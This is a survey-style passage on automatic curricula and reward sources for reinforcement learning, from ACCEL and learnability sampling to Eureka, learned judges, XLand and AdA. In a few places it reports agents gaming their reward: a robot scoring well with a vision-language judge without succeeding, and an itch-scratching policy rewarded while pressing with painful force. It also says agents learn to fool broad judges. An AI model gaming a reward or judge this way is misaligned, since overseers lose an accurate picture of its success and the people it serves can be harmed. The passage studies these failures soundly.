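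Random generation becomes less useful as the number of settings grows, since a smaller share of levels will be near the agent's limits. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, a method that adds mutation, as in POET. ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. It trains the agent on a stored level with high estimated regret, makes a few random edits to that level, and runs the agent on the edited level without training to estimate its regret. If the estimate is also high, ACCEL stores the edited level. This works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret, so that small changes to a useful level often produce another useful level.

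In a maze on a 51-by-51 grid, far larger than any in training, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and those trained with PLR 25%, while agents trained by the other methods failed. ACCEL also did well with POET's two-legged walker. The next table gives the share of test episodes that each agent solved. ALP-GMM is an earlier teacher based on learning progress, which the next part covers.

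| Walker test | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard "hardcore" course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Stumps, gaps and roughness all extreme | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The last row uses POET's thresholds for its hardest category. ACCEL generated many levels in that category with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps and without a novelty bonus or hand-set score limits. But ACCEL trains one agent for all terrains, whereas POET trains a specialist for each, and ACCEL's agent solved only 12% of the levels in that category. When the researchers rebuilt six extreme terrains from POET's published settings, nine of ten ACCEL agents solved at least one terrain at least once in 100 tries. POET's agents had an easier task in one respect, because each practised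 on a single fixed layout while ACCEL's agents met a new layout every time.

People still decide what an edit may change and what counts as a simple starting level. The choice of starting level mattered a good deal for the walker. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that this choice may not always be obvious, since in a game like hide-and-seek a level that is simple to play may be complicated to design. Jiang and colleagues note that, for all these methods, robustness across Θ is of little use if Θ does not resemble the environment where people will use the agent.

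### Learning progress

Regret measures how far the agent is from the best score. It does not measure whether practice will close the gap. Learning progress is an attempt to measure that directly, by comparing the agent's score on a level before and after some training:

Learning progress = score after training − score before training

If practice raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 45% on one maze and from 90% to 91% on another, learning progress is 0.15 on the first and 0.01 on the second. It is zero on an impossible maze. To measure this, the teacher doesn't need a second agent or the best possible score.

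In practice, measurements of improvement are noisy. With ten attempts before training and ten after, and a success rate near one half, chance alone typically shifts the measured improvement by about 0.22, which would hide a real improvement of 0.15. More attempts reduce the noise but use up the computation that the teacher was supposed to save. The teacher also has to assume that the agent will keep improving where it has recently improved, and a brand-new level has no earlier results to base that assumption on.

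Methods based on learning progress have mostly done worse in direct comparisons. In the Procgen experiments, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tried a teacher that favours levels where recent scores have the steepest slope. It beat random order by 3% on average, compared with 28% for PLR, and did clearly worse than random order in one game. In the walker table, ALP-GMM roughly matched ACCEL on gaps but fell far behind on almost everything else. However, these comparisons tested particular programs, which also differed in how they generated and stored levels.

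The two approaches are closely related. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), an earlier method for choosing which past experiences an agent should learn from again, treats expected learning progress as the ideal measure of priority and prediction error as an imperfect substitute. PLR also uses prediction error as a substitute, but to prioritize whole levels.

### Learnability

Learnability is simpler still. If p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds on a level, then

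Learnability = p(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Regret, if the level is solvable (1 − p) | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The formula p(1 − p) can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. In GRPO, an update rule for language models, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is the square root of p(1 − p).

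Learnability and regret disagree most at p = 0, when the agent always fails. If the level is solvable, it has the highest possible regret but zero learnability. A teacher using learnability therefore skips solvable levels that the agent always fails, but it never has to find out whether a level the agent always fails is solvable.

### Do regret estimates measure regret?

By 2024 most UED research used one of two estimates of regret, both built on the agent's prediction of its own reward. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which rewards exceeded the prediction, counting any shortfall as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, uses the best score the agent has ever achieved on the level:

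MaxMC = average over the episode of (best score so far − predicted score)

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined in *No Regrets* whether these estimates find levels worth practising. Two simple examples show why they might not. If an agent has never solved a solvable maze, its best score so far is 0 and its prediction is near 0, so MaxMC is near 0 although the true regret is 1. If it always solves another maze but predicts a score of 0.7 because it sees only the nearest walls, MaxMC is 0.3 although the true regret is 0. The researchers also suspected that their agents predicted scores poorly because they saw so little of each level.

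They built JaxNav, a test environment in which a wheeled robot crosses an 11-metre-square map using simulated laser range readings. They then selected 2,500 random levels so that a trained agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. On solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so a score that rises with success moves in the opposite direction to regret. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its values were so scattered that solved levels often scored about the same as useful ones. The link with success rate is weaker in these plots than the paper's abstract suggests.

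The levels that each method stored are more telling. These are averages over training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
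| Levels selected by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL mostly stored levels that their agents could already solve. The stored levels had about the same learnability as randomly drawn levels, although the comparison is rough because each set of levels involves a different agent.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, *sampling for learnability*, tests the agent on levels instead of relying on predictions. In JaxNav, it runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It trains on those for 50 rounds, then repeats the search. The extra runs are fast because the program does thousands at once and doesn't compute updates from them.

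UED researchers usually test their agents on a few hand-drawn mazes. To test robustness more directly, Rutherford and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random, solvable levels. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, say the bottom 1%, and reported its success rate in only the second runs, so that bad luck in the first runs would not count against it. Finance uses a similar measure, conditional value at risk, for losses in the worst cases.

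They compared the methods in four settings:

- **JaxNav with one robot.** All methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst ones.
- **JaxNav with four robots.** PLR and ACCEL failed to beat random sampling. Sampling for learnability beat all of them.
- **Minigrid mazes.** Most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn mazes, and sampling for learnability was ahead on the worst random ones.
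- **XLand-Minigrid.** This is a grid world with 3 million combinations of rules and goals. Sampling for learnability beat both PLR and random sampling, and PLR had drifted towards combinations with fewer rules.

Random sampling was thus a much stronger competitor than earlier papers had suggested. The tuning may have favored it, because the researchers tuned the learning algorithm for random sampling and reused those settings for every method. Differences in computation may also have affected the comparison. With one robot, the researchers gave sampling for learnability fewer updates so that its total time matched ACCEL's. With four robots, every method had the same number of updates, but on one machine sampling for learnability took about 25 hours, compared with about 18 for ACCEL.

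Two further experiments support the view that the fault lay in the estimates of regret rather than in the idea of regret. Given the true value, 1 − p, and only solvable levels, the regret-seeking teacher did as well as sampling for learnability in JaxNav with one robot. Without the restriction to solvable levels it did poorly, because its selection filled up with impossible ones. In the second experiment, replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL. The exact formula seems to matter less. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

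The method applies less widely than regret. It needs people to define success clearly, and Rutherford and colleagues applied it only where the same action always has the same effect. It can also select only from randomly generated levels, and in a very large task space, 5,000 of them might not include a useful one.

### When regret cannot be removed

Even a perfect measure of regret can favor tasks on which the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm. The agent can't tell which, and it scores +1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. A policy made for one maze would always take the correct arm and score 1. An agent that has to handle both can only guess, so it averages 0, and practice can't lower its regret of 1.

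Suppose Θ also contains ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximizes regret will always choose T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. The agent would still satisfy the minimax-regret guarantee, because its worst-case regret is as low as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

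Their repair applies the minimax-regret rule repeatedly:

1. Train until the agent's worst regret is as low as it can be, and note which levels the teacher used.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and repeat with the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that are still free.

Each round provably keeps the original guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the remaining levels. In the maze example, the agent first learns to guess in the T-mazes, then moves on to ordinary mazes, which look different.

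ReMiDi approximates this with a few rounds. In one experiment, the agent must choose one of 64 levers. On some levels it can see which lever is correct, and on others it has to guess for ten times the reward. Robust PLR, given the true regret, trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed when the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi guessed just as well and always chose the correct lever when it was visible. In a walking test with four simulated robots, where some levels demanded an arbitrary action that the robot could not observe, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344, and robust PLR between −50 and 126.

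Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that it had not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret were too inaccurate for the generator to keep choosing the hopeless levels. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also has to know whether a given sequence of events could have occurred on an earlier level. The researchers could calculate that in their small test environments, but it would be difficult in a realistic one.

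Learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25. Learning progress does better, at least in principle, because the agent's success rate stays at one half however long it practises, so its measured progress is zero.

### Small budgets and known orderings

Sampling for learnability tries out thousands of levels for every hundred it uses, which is affordable only when simulation is cheap. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider the opposite case, in which the teacher can set only a limited number of levels. Their method, SHED, tests the student on a fixed set of evaluation levels and gives the teacher the list of scores. The teacher, a neural network, chooses the next training level, the student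 practises on it for a set time, and SHED tests it again. The teacher's reward is a form of learning progress:

Reward = total improvement across the evaluation levels − η × unevenness of the improvement

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the improvements divided by their mean, and η sets the size of the penalty. If scores on three levels each rise by 0.2, the total is 0.6 and there is no penalty. If one score rises by 0.6 and the other two don't change, the total is the same but the penalty is 1.73η. Dividing by the mean could cause trouble when the mean improvement is close to zero, because the penalty becomes very large.

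Each choice by the teacher requires a whole period of student training, so real examples are scarce. SHED adds artificial examples from a diffusion model that learns to predict how a student's scores will change after training on a given level. Li and colleagues report better results than ACCEL and PAIRED with few interactions on a lunar lander, the two-legged walker and mazes. The gain in efficiency applies mainly to later students, because the teacher must first learn to choose levels by training several others.

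*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents PATH, a method that saves effort by using what people already know about difficulty. PATH arranges levels in a graph whose arrows lead from easier levels to harder ones, for example from a maze to the same maze with one more obstacle. PATH first follows many random paths through the graph, moving to a harder level when the agent's average score passes a threshold and abandoning a path when the agent stays stuck. After enough paths have ended, it concentrates on levels with high estimated regret and explores several harder versions of each one the agent masters. Liu and Chen report that, in mazes and on the walker, PATH produced more robust agents than random sampling, PLR and ACCEL.

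PATH estimates regret by positive value loss, one of the two measures that Rutherford and colleagues found unreliable, although its score threshold keeps it from spending too long on mastered levels. Neither PATH nor SHED includes sampling for learnability among its main baselines, so it is unclear whether they improve on the strongest earlier method. PATH also relies on people for part of the designer's third job, deciding the order of tasks. They don't have to rank every level, but they must specify which changes make a level harder, and PATH assumes that mastering the easier version makes the harder one quick to learn. POET's walkers are a reason for caution, since they learned some of their skills through detours and not by training directly from easy to hard, which had failed to produce those skills.

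## Where does the reward come from if nobody writes one?

A program can generate a million mazes, but a person wrote the one rule that rewards the agent for reaching the exit in each of them. POET likewise used the same reward function for its walkers on every terrain. A generator of tasks with more varied goals needs another source of rewards.

Designers usually have two measures in mind, and it helps to keep them apart. The *reward* is the number that training increases. The *fitness* is the measure by which the designer judges the trained agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which traces the distinction to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009, gives the example of a robot that grasps objects. Its reward might combine the gripper's distance from the object, contact with it and the object's height, but the designer only cares how reliably the robot picks things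 up. In symbols, the designer wants

R* = the reward R that maximises E[ F(A(R)) ]

Here A(R) is the policy that training with reward R produces, F measures that policy's fitness, and E is the average over random outcomes. A method that finds R automatically may still need a person to supply F.

### Curiosity

The most radical option is to do without a goal. An *intrinsic reward* depends on the agent's own learning and not on success at any task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe next:

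r = ‖ f(x, a) − φ(x′) ‖²

The agent sees x, takes action a and then sees x′. The function φ reduces an observation to a list of features, and f is the prediction of the features of x′. Familiar places are easy to predict, so they give little reward and the agent keeps moving on.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. With one choice of features, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, shows how this reward can lead to higher scores. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, while losing brings back the familiar full wall.

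Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent that seeks novelty tends to score points partly because game designers arrange their games to lead players onwards. In a few games where novelty had little to do with score, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Randomness causes a different failure, the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict can keep earning its curiosity bonus by watching a television that shows random channels, because it can never learn to predict them. In one experiment, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal of a nine-room maze never found it, while an agent that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal.

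An old remedy is to reward a reduction in error instead of the error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both ideas to Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the problem as open and propose a version in which a second network estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update:

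r = expected earlier error − current error

On static, the two terms are about equal and the reward is close to zero. The reward again measures learning progress, but on single observations instead of whole levels. Hou and colleagues report that their agents explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher on Atari than agents using earlier methods.

Even a perfect version of this reward would only lead an agent to things it can learn. An agent in a garden could spend years getting steadily better at predicting how leaves fall. If people want it to rake the leaves, it would still need that goal from another source.

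### Goals from a formal language

A program can compose goals if people give it a vocabulary and a grammar. A *reward machine*, for example, is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to its second state when the agent stands in front of a ball, and to its final state when the agent then stands in front of a red square. Reaching the final state gives a reward of 1. The program makes a new task by adding a state or swapping an event, and nobody has to write a new reward. DeepMind's XLand also builds its goals from a small formal language.

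Until recently, research on unsupervised environment design varied the levels and kept the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, a system that generates levels and tasks together. Its levels are grids of up to six rooms containing keys, balls, squares and doors, and its tasks have up to five steps. Most random pairs of task and level make no sense (the task might be to open a red door in a level without doors), and only 2.7% were solvable.

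ATLAS applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of a task and a level instead of levels alone, so it trains on pairs with high estimated regret. The ACCEL version can edit the task as well as the level, for example by adding a step. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while both versions of ATLAS produced capable agents. One variant started with a single room, one object and a one-step task, and did about as well as the others through edits alone. Turning off either level edits or task edits made the agents considerably worse.

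In a further experiment, tasks could mention only objects present in their level. This raised the solvable share to 83.4%, and random pairing caught up with ATLAS, with a success rate of about 92% on the test problems. ATLAS improved by only 1 to 3%, so its advantage had come mostly from discarding impossible pairs. That probably also explains why estimated regret worked here, although Rutherford and colleagues had found it a poor guide to useful levels. A pair the agent has never solved tends to get a low estimate, which in this setting removes most of the bad pairs. One hand-written rule did nearly the same job in a grid, but such a rule would be harder to write for a kitchen.

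The vocabulary limits which tasks the program can generate. Every ATLAS task consists of going to objects, opening them, picking them up or putting them next to each other, and there are only four kinds of object. These can't be combined to express "tidy the room". People also have to supply a *labelling function*, which detects when an event has happened. In a grid world, it can simply read the cells. A household robot would need a reliable way to detect that it is holding a cup, and an error in that detector would affect every task that involves cups. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the assumption of perfect detectors as unrealistic for many real-world problems.

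### Reward code from a language model

Plain English has a much larger vocabulary, and a language model can turn an English description into reward code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do this for simulated robots:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one, and a fitness function F scores the policies.
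4. The program shows GPT-4 the best reward function, its score and how each term in it changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka repeated the cycle for five rounds in each of five separate runs per task, producing 400 candidate rewards per task. On 24 of 29 tasks (83%), its reward matched or beat the one written by the task's expert designers. The average improvement was 52% on a scale normalized to the expert reward. Both rewards were tested with learning settings that people had tuned for the expert rewards, so the settings did not favour Eureka. Using a Eureka reward and a curriculum devised by the researchers, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which no one had managed before.

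Step 3 limits this result because people had written F for all 29 tasks. For opening a cabinet, F checks whether the drawer has moved past 0.39 on the simulator's scale. For a running humanoid, it measures the distance gained. F was used both to pick the winner from hundreds of candidates and to grade it, and that winner was compared with one finished expert reward per task. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the "human-level reward design" in the paper's title. Given a trustworthy measure of success, a language model and a lot of simulation can find a better training reward than an expert did.

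This still spares designers a lot of work, because F is often one line of code, while they have to adjust the detailed reward by trial and error. But F can be wrong or missing, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks may not have one. They tried replacing F with written human feedback to teach a humanoid to run. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting gait to the one trained with F, although the new gait was a little slower.

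Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka only moves the effort into defining the fitness function F. Their system, LEARN-Opt, uses language models to generate both the performance measures and the rewards from a description of the robot and the goal. They report results as good as Eureka's or better. However, the average candidate reward failed, so the system has to run several times to find a good one.

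*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a broader comparison. Its method, ERA-U, searches for a reward without access to the benchmark score, using instead a vision-language model's rating of how fully the robot completed the task. Across 21 tasks, it ranked above all but one of the earlier methods that did use the score. Hiding the score from the search therefore hurts performance less than one might expect. The researchers did choose ERA-U's settings using benchmark scores on four of those tasks, but the ranking held when they excluded those four, so ERA-U was not simply fitted to them. People still needed the score to design the method, though not to run it on each new task.

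### Judges that watch the result

A vision-language model, used as a judge, rates the agent's success from images of what it did. In principle it can score any task that someone can describe. *RDA* (2026), the method ERA-U descends from, uses such a model to work out why a behaviour failed, while Eureka receives only numerical feedback.

But the agent also learns from the judge's mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut earned increasing reward from its judge but never succeeded. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly.

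Better judges will make fewer of these errors, but a video does not show everything. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared people's ratings of task completion with benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.78 for simple manipulation and 0.36 for a suite of robots that assist patients. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned a high benchmark reward. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, which is enough to cause severe pain, but a judge would need the force readings to notice.

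A judge that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that as a policy improves, its failures can become rarer but harder for a fixed judge to detect.

### Programs and votes

The reward is much harder to fool when a program can check the answer. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment for language models as a question template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier that scores answers. Its Sudoku verifier checks that the grid obeys the rules. It needs no stored solution, so the generator can produce puzzles that nobody has solved. In Absolute Zero, a language model sets its own coding tasks, and the system checks answers by running the code. However, a verifier tests only what its author thought to test, and many worthwhile tasks have no verifier.

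Majority voting is a substitute that requires fewer resources. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. If nine of 16 attempts give 12 and seven give 15, training rewards the nine even if 15 is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the reward is least reliable where the model has most to learn. Training can then reinforce the error. In one experiment in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Voting doesn't help with essays or advice, because no two answers match.

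### Training the judge as well

For tasks of that kind, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a learned judge and keep training it. One language model, the Challenger, writes tasks. Another, the Solver, answers them, and the Judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Each round has three stages:

1. **Train the Challenger.** Its reward for a task is 1 minus the Solver's average score, with a deduction if the task resembles others in the batch.
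2. **Train the Solver.** The program picks the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most and rewards the Solver with the Judge's scores. Choosing by variation extends the idea of learnability to answers that are better or worse instead of right or wrong.
3. **Train the Judge.** It learns from pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better.

If the Judge picked the better answer in each pair, it would only learn its own prejudices. The researchers therefore label the pairs by how the models produced them. They prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. They also prefer an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks over one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Training then reduces

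loss = −log σ( J(better) − J(worse) )

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the Judge scores the preferred answer further above the other.

Chu and colleagues checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the training loop. In the Solver–Challenger pairs, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels at first and about 66% later, as the tasks grew harder for both models. In the subtask pairs, agreement was only 21.1% in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth, then rose to between 70 and 80%. Many of the labels the Judge learned from early on were therefore probably wrong.

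The method still worked. These are average benchmark scores for a model with 4 billion parameters, along with those of R-Zero, a similar system that relies on voting:

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a trained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a fixed Judge levelled off after about three rounds, while the full version was still improving at the tenth. Training the Judge helped, but the fixed Judge accounts for 6.8 of the 11.2 points gained on open-ended tasks. That Judge was an existing reward model, trained on preferences curated by people and AI together. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore applies to the tasks but not to the standard J-Zero uses to score them. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training.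 And since other language models grade the open-ended benchmarks, some of the gain may come from learning what such graders score highly.

### Is reward design moved or removed?

All of these methods reduce the work people do on rewards, but they still require people to supply something. They differ greatly in how many tasks one piece of human work can cover.

| Source of reward | What people still supply | What it covers |
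|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | An environment where exploring is useful; the features to predict | Any behaviour, but no particular goal |
| Reward machines | Events and detectors for them | Every task that combines those events |
| Eureka | A success measure and the simulator | One task |
| Program verifier | The checking program | Every problem of one type |
| Majority vote | A model that is usually right | Questions with short, comparable answers |
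| J-Zero | A judge that already has reasonable taste | Almost any written task |

Those who think the effort has only moved can point to the middle column. *RLVP* calls verifiers "scarce and valuable resources". They can be slow to run and take a lot of work to write. In the paper's theorem-proving experiments, GPUs sat nearly idle while CPUs checked each proof step.

One Sudoku verifier can score more puzzles than any model will ever attempt, so the human work per puzzle is practically zero. This largely answers the complaint that designing rewards takes new work for each task.

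But a verifier that can check many tasks may not cover many kinds of task. A million sorting problems of growing length are still sorting problems, like the endless row of switches in Zhu and Van Roy's example. To get a new kind of task, someone has to write another verifier or rely on a judge broad enough to cover it. Agents have learned to fool the broad judges, and the verifiers that are hardest to fool cover the narrowest range of tasks. All of these systems face that trade-off, so the claim that open-endedness replaces reward design is too strong. The tasks an open-ended generator produces can only be as varied as its success test allows, and people still supply that test or the model that applies it.

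Some systems already use a language model to write the verifiers too. Someone then has to check for the kind of shared misreading that UI-Mate looks for in its generated tasks.

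## Do agents trained on generated tasks cope with unfamiliar ones?

An agent can solve everything its generator produces and still have learned nothing useful elsewhere. To check for this, researchers hold some tasks back, or write new ones by hand, and give them to the agent after training. Most of these tests are *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent gets no practice on the test tasks first. The usual measure is the generalization gap:

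Gap = average score on training tasks − average score on unseen tasks

The gap between an agent's scores on training tasks and on unseen tasks means little unless the training score is high, because an agent that fails at every task also has no gap. How much the unseen tasks differ from the training tasks also matters.

### How many levels are enough?

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, the suite of 16 procedurally generated video games later used to test PLR. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels drawn from the game's full range. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, which allowed about two million steps per level for an agent with 100 levels and about 2,000 for one with 100,000.

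In almost every Procgen game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The same actions always produce the same results in a given Procgen level, so an agent trained on few levels can succeed by largely memorizing what to do in each.

A second experiment showed clearly that agents were memorizing levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent on a fixed sequence of levels, which it played in order until it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the order was shuffled and other levels were added, however, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Many older benchmarks, including the Atari games, train agents on roughly this kind of fixed sequence.

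In many games, a larger set also raised the score on the *training* levels, once the set was big enough. This is more surprising, since one would expect more levels to be harder to master. The researchers' explanation is that a large set happens to include easy levels, and what agents learn on them helps with the harder ones, so the variety partly serves as a curriculum. Larger neural networks also learned faster and generalized better.

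Training on varied levels did not fully prepare agents for new ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) described significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 Procgen games, using the standard training sets of a few hundred levels. Procgen is also a mild test, because the same program generates the training levels and the unseen ones, and people wrote the rules and reward of every game.

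### Games made from a list of conditions

DeepMind's XLand generates the goals as well as the layouts. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it as a three-dimensional space of tasks, each with three parts:

task = (world, goals, other players)

A program builds the world, or starting layout, by arranging ready-made tiles into floors, ramps and walls, then placing the players and movable objects. The objects come in four shapes and three colours. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other sends an object or a rival back to its starting place after three seconds.

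Each player has a goal, built from conditions such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "my opponent can see me". The only relations are being near, on, seeing and holding, together with their opposites. A goal lists one or more options, and each option is a set of conditions that must hold at the same time. Every condition is worth 1 if true and 0 if false, so the reward at each step is

r = the maximum, over the options, of the minimum of that option's conditions

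The reward is 1 when every condition in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. Hide-and-seek, for which Baker and colleagues wrote a special reward, needs only one condition per side. The seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me".

A random combination often makes a poor task. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere and the player starts beside it, standing still earns full reward. XLand therefore tries each proposed task with the current agent and with a simple control policy that has learned nothing. It keeps the task if the agent seldom scores highly but usually does better than the control, and the control does badly. This resembles POET's minimal criterion, but the comparison with the control also removes tasks that reward an agent whatever it does. A population of agents trains at once, and the thresholds for accepting tasks change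 along with it. When the researchers drew tasks uniformly at random instead, the agents learned much less.

The other players are also agents, some from earlier rounds of training. Each new generation first imitates the previous one and then outperforms it.

Scores on different XLand tasks are hard to compare, because one goal may be achievable for a whole episode and another only for a moment. Stooke and colleagues normalize the scores and look at percentiles across the evaluation tasks. A rise in the lowest percentiles means the agent has improved on its worst tasks, an improvement that an average could hide.

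After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. It also did well at hand-written versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag, none of which had appeared in training. One of its generally useful habits was to move objects around in an unfamiliar situation until it recognized that its goal was met, although it never observed the reward.

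An agent earns some reward if it achieves its goal for just one of an episode's 900 steps, so "some reward on every task" is a low bar. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as general rather than optimal for any particular task. Training it for 100 million more steps on a single new task, about half an hour of computing, could raise its score drastically. Agents trained on the same task from scratch often failed completely. The broad training may therefore have been more valuable as preparation for learning a new task than as a substitute for that learning.

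### Learning a new task in a few tries

AdA, XLand's successor, is trained to learn quickly. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They added hidden rules to XLand, so that two objects might turn into a third when they touch. In one hand-written test, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, but the wrong pair disappears, and the agent can only find out which pair is right by trying.

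AdA therefore gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not. Training increases the total

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

where R₁ is the reward in the first trial and Rₖ the reward in the last. An agent that sacrifices some reward in the first trial to test the rules can earn it back later, so training favours agents that experiment and remember. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. Whatever AdA learns about a new task, it holds in memory.

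AdA and people both attempted 30 hand-written tasks, and both improved over repeated trials at a broadly similar pace. The "human timescale" in the paper's title refers only to this pace during the test. Before the test, AdA had practised on more tasks than a person could attempt in many lifetimes, while the people had years of experience with solid objects and games.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the ingredients one at a time:

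- They compared random sampling with two automatic curricula, a filter like XLand's and a version of PLR. Both curricula did better.
- They compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. The larger pool gave better results on held-out tasks.
- They varied the network from about 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger networks adapted better, particularly when they had more trials to learn from.

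The second result contrasts with Procgen, where 10,000 levels could be enough. Procgen's levels differ in layout, but XLand's tasks also differ in their goals and rules, so training has far more variation to cover. More tasks help only if they add something new, and AdA's tasks still share the same physics, a few kinds of object and a list of rule types that people drew up.

### Random machines and hand-made puzzles

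DeepMind needed a great deal of computing power for XLand. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) took a less demanding approach in *Kinetix*, a space of two-dimensional physics problems that can be simulated fast enough to run billions of steps during training. Each level is a collection of circles and polygons, some connected by joints, with motors and thrusters that the agent controls. In every level, the agent has to make the green shape touch the blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red.

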